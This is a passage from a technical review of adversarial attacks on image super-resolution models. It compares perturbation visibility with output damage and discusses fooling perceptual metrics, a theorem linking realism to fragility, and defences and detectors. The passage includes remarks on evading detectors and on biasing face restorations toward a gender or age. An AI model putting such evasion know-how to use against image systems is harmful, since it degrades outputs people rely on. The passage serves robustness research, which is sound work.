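The gap of about 2 dB between detailed and smooth regions held at every factor from 2 to 30. This is surprising, because Huang and colleagues argue elsewhere that fine detail is hardest for these models to reconstruct. They suggest that random sampling performs best because it adapts to different kinds of image.

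The experiment varied where the attack measures damage, but the perturbation could go anywhere in the image in all three cases, so the result does not show that a perturbation hidden in texture would be weak. The nearly equal input PSNRs suggest that the perturbation changed the image by about the same amount each time. The size of the detailed regions could also explain the result. If they fill a small part of most images, an attack that measures damage only there ignores damage everywhere else, while the output PSNR is computed over the whole image. Huang and colleagues do not report how much of each image counted as detailed.

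Still, the result suggests that smooth areas such as sky contribute much of the damage, so a map of thresholds could weaken the attack by reducing the perturbation there. Attacks on the clothing pictures in *AdvJND* lost strength in this way. But a perturbation can also damage areas it does not touch. When Choi and colleagues changed only a central rectangle, the distortion spread beyond it, though the attack was much weaker than one on the whole image.

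A direct test would compute two perturbations for the same model and pictures, one with a uniform limit and one with limits from a threshold map, and scale them to the same input PSNR. Comparing the output PSNRs would show how much hiding the perturbation weakens the attack, and a test with viewers would show whether the perturbation is harder to see. The high-frequency constraint is most promising for images shown at normal size, because the models are most sensitive to the patterns that people see least, but zooming in removes most of that advantage.

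### Does ε alone decide?

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, propose that an attack's stealthiness is "determined entirely by ε" and that the loss function does not affect it. Their evidence is that adding fine detail to the low-resolution image never changed their colour-difference figure by more than 0.05 at any of five limits from 1/255 to 16/255.

That measure ignores pattern and the added detail was slight, so the result doesn't show what happens when the pattern changes a lot. Other experiments with equal limits suggest that the pattern matters. Choi and colleagues limited both of their frequency attacks on EDSR to 8 levels, but they describe clear damage to the input only for the low-frequency one. Sharif and colleagues' two sets of pictures also shared a limit, and people found one set much harder to recognise. Choi and colleagues report that input damage can differ greatly between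 tasks and models under the same ε, so their 2021 paper measures the input as well as the output.

The LPIPS difference between Huang and colleagues' low-resolution images for LIIF and CiaoSR is weaker evidence, because the real limits for the two models may have differed.

The pixel limit ε does limit how visible a perturbation can become, because no pixel value can change by more than ε. At a limit of 1 level, the design of the pattern makes little difference to visibility. At 8 levels or more, visibility depends on the attack's design, which also determines how much of the allowed change the attack uses.

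### Fooling the metric

A perceptual limit works only as well as its formula measures visibility, and the attacker searches for visible changes that the formula misses. LPIPS is especially vulnerable because it is itself a neural network. The step formula for Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent, for example, favours changes that barely affect the network's features, whether or not a person can see them.

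Laidlaw and colleagues' viewing study gives some evidence that this happens. People noticed one of the two attacks three times as often as the other, although both had the same LPIPS limit.

The usual solution is to build a more robust metric. E-LPIPS averages the score over many randomly transformed copies of the two images, so a change has to fool the network on all of them at once. R-LPIPS computes the score with a network trained on adversarial examples. Both are harder to fool, but neither guarantees that every visible change gets a high score.

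Results on classifiers suggest how much such training might help. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one on attacks limited by LPIPS. When any of five other kinds of attack could be used against it, it labelled 32.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 12.3% after training on L2 attacks and 0.5% after training on L∞ attacks. That is a large improvement, though two thirds of the pictures were still mislabelled. Resisting a wrong label is a different task from judging visibility, so these figures are only a rough guide.

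A threshold map like the one Fernandez and colleagues use avoids this problem. It depends only on the clean image, so the program computes it before the search begins and the attacker cannot change it. Its mistakes, such as the fringe along a roofline, stay in the same places for every attack, so a tester can look for them in advance.

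## Weighing visibility against damage

A perturbation limit is hard to interpret without knowing the damage the attack caused. A limit of 8 levels is higher than necessary if 2 levels already ruin the output, and an attack that looks weak may have used only a small share of its limit. Choi and colleagues (2020) addressed this by plotting a curve for each model, with input PSNR on the horizontal axis, output PSNR on the vertical axis, and a point for each of six limits from 1 to 32 levels. A curve closer to the upper left corner indicates a more robust model, because the attack changed the LR image more and harmed the output less.

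### One model from 1/255 to 16/255

Huang and colleagues published enough numbers to draw such a curve for LIIF on BSD100 at factor 4. In the table, amplification is the typical output error divided by the typical change in the LR image. The last column gives the drop in output PSNR per decibel drop in input PSNR, both measured from the row above.

| Stated limit | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR (dB) | Typical output error (levels) | Amplification | Output dB lost per input dB |
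|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 54.75 | 35.77 | 4 | 8.9 | |
| 2/255 | 49.15 | 27.14 | 11 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 43.77 | 20.36 | 24 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| 8/255 | 38.36 | 16.62 | 38 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| 16/255 | 32.52 | 14.63 | 47 | 7.8 | 0.3 |

The last column would be 1 throughout if LIIF's output error grew in proportion to the perturbation. Up to a stated limit of 4/255, the error grows faster than that. Above 4/255, further increases in visibility add less and less damage. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 nearly doubles the typical change in the LR image, from 3.1 to 6.0 levels, but raises the typical output error only from 38 to 47.

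The error has to level off because colour values stop at 0 and 255. For a photograph whose values typically lie 60 levels from their average, replacing the whole SR output with a uniform image of the average colour would give an output PSNR of 12.6 dB. At 14.63 dB the output is already close to that, so little of the image is left to damage.

The curve has the same shape at other enlargement factors. The first doubling of the distortion limit lowers the output PSNR by about 8 dB at both factor 2 and factor 30. The last doubling lowers it by 2.3 dB at factor 2 and 1.8 dB at factor 30.

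These numbers support a limit near the bend, at a stated ε of 4/255 or slightly above. Because of LIIF's pixel scale, that is probably a change of about 2 8-bit levels. The PSNR figures don't depend on the pixel scale, which is a good reason to plot them instead of ε.

The bend is also near the point, about 42 dB, at which half of the participants in one viewing test noticed the multi-step attack on the macaw photograph. Interpolation between the rows above gives about 19 dB at the output for 42 dB at the input, a typical error of 28 levels. The viewing test used larger photographs and an attack on a classifier, so the match is only rough. At the other end of the table, the 1/255 perturbation may be lost when the image is saved to an 8-bit file.

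A curve of damage against visibility depends on the attack's search as well as on the model. Huang and colleagues weakened their own search by measuring the loss at fewer positions. With one position in each of about 9,800 blocks, the output PSNR was 17.07 dB, a typical error of 36 levels. With only six blocks it was 26.57 dB, a typical error of 12 levels. The two attacks changed the LR image almost equally, with input PSNRs of 38.35 and 38.54 dB. The second result alone would make LIIF seem much more robust than it is.

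### More steps or a larger limit

*RefSR-Adv*, the attack on reference photographs, compares the effect of a better search with that of a larger distortion limit. The results below are for DATSR, the most fragile of the four models it tested, on the 126 image groups mentioned earlier.

| Limit | Steps | PSNR of the changed reference (dB) | Output PSNR against the true image (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
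| No attack | | | 27.76 |
| 2/255 | 50 | 47.12 | 23.77 |
| 4/255 | 50 | 41.49 | 19.98 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 37.98 | 22.15 |
| 8/255 | 30 | 36.59 | 18.45 |
| 8/255 | 50 | 36.15 | 17.12 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 35.80 | 15.76 |
| 16/255 | 50 | 31.49 | 15.85 |

Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 at 8/255 did slightly more damage than doubling the limit to 16/255. The extra steps lowered the PSNR of the reference by 0.35 dB, and the larger limit by 4.66 dB. The result was the same on MASA, a convolutional network. On the other two models the larger limit did 0.5 and 0.9 dB more damage, but it also made the perturbation more visible, by about as much as in the first comparison. An attack with a limit of 4/255 and 50 steps did more damage and was less visible than one with 8/255 and 10 steps.

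The paper describes a limit of 8/255 as the best balance between damage and stealth. For DATSR, a limit of 4/255 already caused a loss of 7.78 dB, compared with 10.64 dB at 8/255, and the typical change to the reference image was about half as large (2.1 levels compared with 4.0).

These output figures aren't directly comparable with those for LIIF, because they measure the distance to the true photograph, and DATSR's output differs from it even without an attack. If the model's own error and the attack's error are unrelated, their squares add, and the PSNR between DATSR's clean and attacked outputs is roughly 26, 21, 17.5 and 16 dB for limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. The amplification falls from about 11 to 6, so this curve flattens too.

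As a control, the paper replaced the perturbation with Gaussian noise "at ε=8/255". This lowered the output PSNR of the four models by 0.01 to 0.20 dB, compared with 3.6 to 10.6 dB for the attack. The paper does not say whether ε was the noise's standard deviation or a cap on it, and gives no PSNR for the noisy reference. If it was the standard deviation, the noise had a PSNR of about 30 dB and was larger than the attack's perturbation, which would make the control very convincing.

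Measuring against the true photograph can also mislead. *RefSR-Adv* reports that the attack works better when the reference resembles the LR image more closely. DATSR lost 10.64 dB with the most similar references and 8.63 dB with the least similar. But the attacked outputs scored nearly the same, at 17.12 and 17.56 dB respectively. About three quarters of the difference between the two losses arose because the clean output was 1.57 dB worse with the least similar references.

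### How much EDSR amplifies a perturbation

The decibel gap between input and output converts directly into an amplification. For EDSR on Set5 with a limit of 8/255, the figures of Choi and colleagues give

$$\frac{\text{output RMSE}}{\text{input RMSE}} = 10^{(41.37-17.05)/20} \approx 16.4$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error, the "typical" error used throughout.

At an upscaling factor of 4, the ratio of output to input L2 norms is 4 times the ratio of root-mean-square errors, because the output has 16 times as many values and the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values. For a 120 × 80 LR image, the L2 norm is about 370 levels for the perturbation and about 24,300 for the output error, which is 66 times as large.

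Plain enlargement gives a baseline for both amplification ratios. Turning every LR pixel into a 4 × 4 block leaves the typical error unchanged and multiplies the L2 norm by 4, so the baseline is 1 for EDSR's 16.4 and 4 for its 66. A paper that quotes an amplification should state which ratio it used, because the two differ by a factor of 4. It should also state the distortion limit, since LIIF's amplification varied from 8 to 15 across the limits tested.

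### Why realistic outputs make a model sensitive

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) proved in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* that high amplification can't be removed completely from one important kind of model, even with better training.

They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

$$\lVert f(y_1) - f(y_2)\rVert \le K\,\lVert y_1 - y_2\rVert$$

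holds for every pair of LR images that can occur. It is the largest amplification the model can produce between any two such inputs.

They want two things from an output. It should look like a real photograph, and it should be consistent, meaning that shrinking it gives back the LR image. One quantity covers both. Pair every true large image with its LR image, then pair every model output with its LR image. The Wasserstein distance W between the two collections is the average distance the pairs of one would have to move to turn into the other, using the cheapest matching. If W is 0, nobody could tell the model's pairs from real ones. The theorem is

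$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

As the outputs become more realistic and consistent, W shrinks towards 0 and K must grow without limit.

The theorem needs only a few assumptions:

- Shrinking loses information, so that a nonzero share of LR images have more than one possible original.
- The model is deterministic, meaning that the same LR image always gives the same output.
- The images and their LR versions have a joint probability density.

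The result does not depend on the network's design or training, and it also covers noisy or blurred inputs. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the images, the degradation and the choice of norm, but they are the same for every model whose W is below a chosen bound.

The proof is easiest to follow with a picture like the licence plate described earlier, where a smudged digit could be a 0 or an 8.

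1. Because information is lost, there are LR images with two groups of plausible originals, each with a fair probability. The groups are at least some distance β apart.
2. Match the real pairs with the model's pairs as cheaply as possible. The average move is small, so only a few pairs move further than a distance d, which is proportional to √W.
3. Since so few pairs move far, at least one ambiguous LR image y has both a "0" original and an "8" original matched within d.
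4. The match for the "0" is something the model really produces. It is an output close to the "0" picture, from an LR image y₁ within d of y. The same holds for the "8" and another LR image, y₂.
5. So y₁ and y₂ are at most 2d apart, while their outputs are at least β − 2d apart. The amplification between them is at least (β − 2d)/2d.

With β = 100 and d = 1, the amplification is at least 98/2, or 49. If the model improves until d = 0.1, the amplification is at least 499. A good deterministic model has to produce a 0 for some of these plates and an 8 for others, although their LR images are almost identical, so its output must switch abruptly somewhere between them.

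Realism alone doesn't require strong amplification of input changes. In a small example, Ohayon and colleagues measure a random number with noise that varies as much as the number itself. Multiplying each measurement by 0.71 gives guesses with exactly the right spread, which counts as perfectly realistic here, and amplifies changes in the measurement by only 0.71. But the guesses are not consistent, because each one always comes with the same leftover noise. When the researchers trained a network to be both realistic and consistent, its output zigzagged steeply as the measurement changed.

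The theorem explains why pursuing realism makes a network more fragile, but it has limited bearing on actual attacks. Nobody knows m₁ and m₂ for photographs, so it gives no minimum amplification for any particular network. It also guarantees only that a steep jump between two plausible pictures exists somewhere. The fingerprint patterns in EDSR's attacked outputs are a different kind of failure. EDSR produces blurry images, which keeps it well away from W = 0, yet it still amplifies a perturbation 16 times, so the pursuit of realism can't account for all fragility.

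### Fourteen models at one level

Ohayon and colleagues tested whether real models follow the trend by attacking 14 super-resolution models at factor 4, including ESRGAN, RRDB and two versions of SwinIR, a transformer. They used the attack of Choi and colleagues with a limit of 1 level and averaged the amplification over 100 images. To estimate W, they fed matching patches of the LR image and the output to an image classifier and compared its features with those for real pairs.

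The models with more realistic and consistent outputs were more sensitive, and this held for all three ways of producing the LR images. Models far from the trend appear in an appendix, not in the main plots. They don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum sensitivity, so a model can be both unrealistic and fragile.

Ohayon and colleagues define their average as a ratio of norms, but they describe it as how many levels the output changes for each level of change in the input. That description fits the ratio of typical errors, which is a quarter as large at factor 4. This mismatch affects any comparison with the EDSR figures.

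They also showed damage that leaves no trace of an attack. They shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels and restored them at factor 16 with GFPGAN, a network that produces very realistic faces. The attack, limited to 16/255, pushed the outputs towards faces a classifier would call female. A second classifier labelled 63.3% of GFPGAN's ordinary outputs female and 72.2% of the attacked ones. The attack failed on an RRDB network trained on the same data for pixel accuracy, where the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. A similar attack raised the average age that software assigned to GFPGAN's faces from 32.3 to 38.8 years.

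The changed outputs still look like ordinary faces, so they would not alert a viewer. The inputs reportedly showed barely any difference, but the noise already in them probably helped to hide the perturbation, which would be easier to see in a clean image.

### Models that use randomness

Only a stochastic model, one that can give different outputs for the same LR image, can be perfectly realistic and consistent at once. Given the smudged plate, it can produce a 0 on some runs and an 8 on others, in the right proportions, so its output need not switch abruptly as the input changes. Diffusion models are stochastic because they start from random noise.

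Randomness in diffusion models removes the theorem's reason to expect fragility, but it doesn't prove that these models are robust. Ohayon and colleagues tested none of them, and *RefSR-Adv* left them out because their random steps differ from the fixed mapping of other models. Fixing the random seed to get repeatable results also makes a diffusion model deterministic, and the theorem then applies again if the model's outputs remain realistic and consistent across LR images.

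Randomness in the super-resolution model also complicates the curve. Two runs on the same clean LR image give different outputs, which limits the output PSNR even without an attack. A tester would need to run the clean image many times and report how much further apart the attacked outputs are.

### The same network trained twice

ESRGAN and RRDB share one architecture, so comparing them is the cleanest test of how much robustness is lost by training for realism. In the BSD100 results of Choi and colleagues at 8/255, the PSNR between attacked and clean outputs fell to 14.59 dB for RRDB and 9.57 dB for ESRGAN. The ESRGAN figure is lower than the PSNR between a blank card and the photograph in the earlier example.

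Each network received its own perturbation in that comparison, so one LR image may have changed more than the other. The transfer experiments avoid this problem when the attacker computes the perturbation on a third model. ESRGAN and RRDB then receive the same LR image, so the perturbation is equally visible in both cases. Across the six other source models, ESRGAN's output PSNR was 6.9 to 10.8 dB lower than RRDB's.

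The one exception is perturbations computed for RRDB itself, on which ESRGAN scored 15.86 dB and RRDB 14.59 dB. This is unsurprising, since those perturbations are tailored to RRDB's weights.

Reference-based models show a weaker version of the same effect. *RefSR-Adv* compared versions trained only for pixel accuracy with versions also trained for realism. After the attack, the realistic version had lower output PSNR for all four models, by 0.4 dB for SSMTF and up to 4.9 dB for MASA. Part of that gap existed before the attack, because training for realism also lowers PSNR on clean images. For SSMTF, the attack itself lowered PSNR slightly more in the pixel-accurate version.

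The paper finds a bigger difference depending on how the models handle the reference image. TTSR and MASA shrink it before matching textures, which filters out fine patterns, and lost 3.6 and 5.0 dB respectively. DATSR and SSMTF use it at full size and lost 10.6 and 9.3 dB.

### Defences that raise the price

A defence moves the curve towards the upper left, so the attacker needs a more visible change to do the same damage. Choi and colleagues tested two that need no retraining, both on EDSR with a limit of 8/255. The one-pixel resize described earlier raised the output PSNR from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. Self-ensembling raised it to 23.47 dB, cutting the typical error from 40 levels to 17. In self-ensembling, the model enlarges eight flipped and rotated copies of the image, then the outputs are turned back and averaged. This helps because a perturbation tuned to one orientation does much less damage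 in the other seven.

Resizing also harms clean images. Choi and colleagues (2020) found that randomly resizing LR images lowered the quality of a small EDSR's output from 27.54 to 26.32 dB, measured against the true photographs.

Both results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. One who does can compute gradients through the resizing, or through all eight copies with about eight times the computation. Choi and colleagues report no such attack, so the two figures are upper estimates of the protection.

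#### Changing the training

Adversarial training feeds the model attacked LR images and teaches it to produce the correct output anyway. The 2020 paper compared it with a new method, entropy regularisation, which adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_r + \lambda L_e$$

L_r is the usual error against the true image. L_e is low when the features in the last layer before enlargement take predictable values, and a small network learns how probable each value is. Keeping L_e low makes the features change little when the input changes. The method also adds random noise to the features during training.

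Entropy regularisation raised EDSR's output PSNR from 31.65 to 41.03 dB under an attack on the network's internal features with a perturbation limit of 4/255. It also helped against the usual gradient attack, which was stronger, except with the small network CARN at 4/255. Against the gradient attack, it did better than one-step adversarial training, and combining the two worked best. Adding noise without the entropy term didn't help, because the network learned to spread its feature values further apart than the noise could blur.

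The protection somewhat reduces quality on clean images. With λ at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, EDSR's PSNR on these images was 27.54, 27.53, 27.28 and 26.41 dB. The paper uses λ = 1 for most models, which lowered EDSR's PSNR by about a quarter of a decibel.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LIIF on 8,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones. Quality on clean images rose very slightly, and their vulnerability measure, CLEVER, fell from 0.1645 to 0.1225. CLEVER draws random perturbations near the clean image, computes how steeply the damage rises at each one and keeps the steepest. It is a poor substitute here for a curve of damage against perturbation size, because LIIF's amplification grows by two thirds between 1/255 and 4/255, and the slope near the clean image doesn't predict that. Huang and colleagues give no output PSNR for the fine-tuned model under attack.

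#### Filtering only suspicious images

Yue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, published the clearest figures on how much image quality a defence sacrifices. Their defence splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and randomly deletes some of the finest ones, where attacks put most of their changes. The network does the same to its internal features. Because this also removes real detail, a small classifier first decides whether the image has been attacked, and clean images skip the filter. They added the defence and adversarial training to CDC, a model for photographs from real cameras. PSNR is again measured against the true image.

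| Limit (levels) | CDC (dB) | CDC with the defence (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.33 | 29.30 |
| 1 | 28.37 | 28.61 |
| 2 | 26.32 | 27.94 |
| 4 | 23.05 | 27.65 |
| 6 | 20.70 | 27.27 |
| 8 | 18.98 | 26.88 |

An attack limited to 2 levels did more damage to plain CDC than an attack limited to 8 levels did to the defended model. An attacker would therefore need a limit more than four times as high to do the same damage to the defended model. The defense lowers quality on clean images by 0.03 dB.

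But the attack used only 10 rounds, and the gains from extra steps on DATSR suggest that a longer search would do better. The random filter also gives the attacker noisy gradients, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Yue and colleagues report no attack designed to get around this noise.

### What software can detect

Software reads exact pixel values, so viewing distance, contrast and texture don't limit it as they limit people. If the owner of an image has stored a hash, a short code computed from the file, then changing one pixel value by one level gives a different code. The LR image in a reference-based attack passes this check because the attack changes only the reference image, so only a hash of the reference would reveal the change.

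Without a clean copy or a hash, a detector has to recognise the perturbation itself. Yue and colleagues trained their classifier on frequency maps, in which attacked images had more high-frequency content and less in the middle frequencies. They report no detection rate, but one can be estimated from their other results. With the filter always on, the model scored 28.45 dB on clean images and 27.67 dB on images attacked at a limit of 4 levels. When the classifier decided which images to filter, the scores were 29.30 and 27.65 dB. Clean quality recovered almost completely, so the classifier must have let most clean images through unfiltered. The attacked score barely changed, so it must have caught most attacked images, since any it missed would go unfiltered and adversarial training without a filter scored only 23.78 dB.

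In one of the viewing tests, people's estimated detection rate for changes of that size, 4 levels, was 7%. The images and attacks were different, but the comparison suggests that software can detect perturbations that most viewers miss.

Measuring the amount of fine detail in an image would not be enough to detect an attack. Huang and colleagues found that the share of high-frequency content in BSD100 images was 32.03% before the attack, 32.19% at a stated limit of 1/255, 33.10% at 4/255 and 38.15% at 16/255. Clean images differ far more than this, with averages of 16.56% on Set5 and 40.75% on Urban100, a set of city scenes. An untouched photograph of a building can therefore have more fine detail than an attacked portrait, so a detector has to learn how a perturbation is arranged.

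Yue and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of attack, and they did not attack the classifier itself during training. An attacker could look for a perturbation that the classifier accepts as clean, which would also switch off the filter. Coarser patterns might avoid detection too, but against EDSR they required a large, visible change. Fine patterns are the hardest for people to see at normal size but the easiest for this classifier to detect, so a perturbation that escapes one tends to be noticed by the other.

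The one-pixel resize could also be used to detect attacks. A program would enlarge the LR image directly and again after resizing it by a pixel, then compare the outputs. For images attacked at 8/255, EDSR's direct output was typically 40 levels from the clean one and the resized version 14, so the two outputs must differ by roughly 26 levels or more. The difference should be much smaller for clean images, since even random resizing lowered their quality by only 1.2 dB. Choi and colleagues did not test this as a detector, and an attacker who made the perturbation survive resizing would defeat it.
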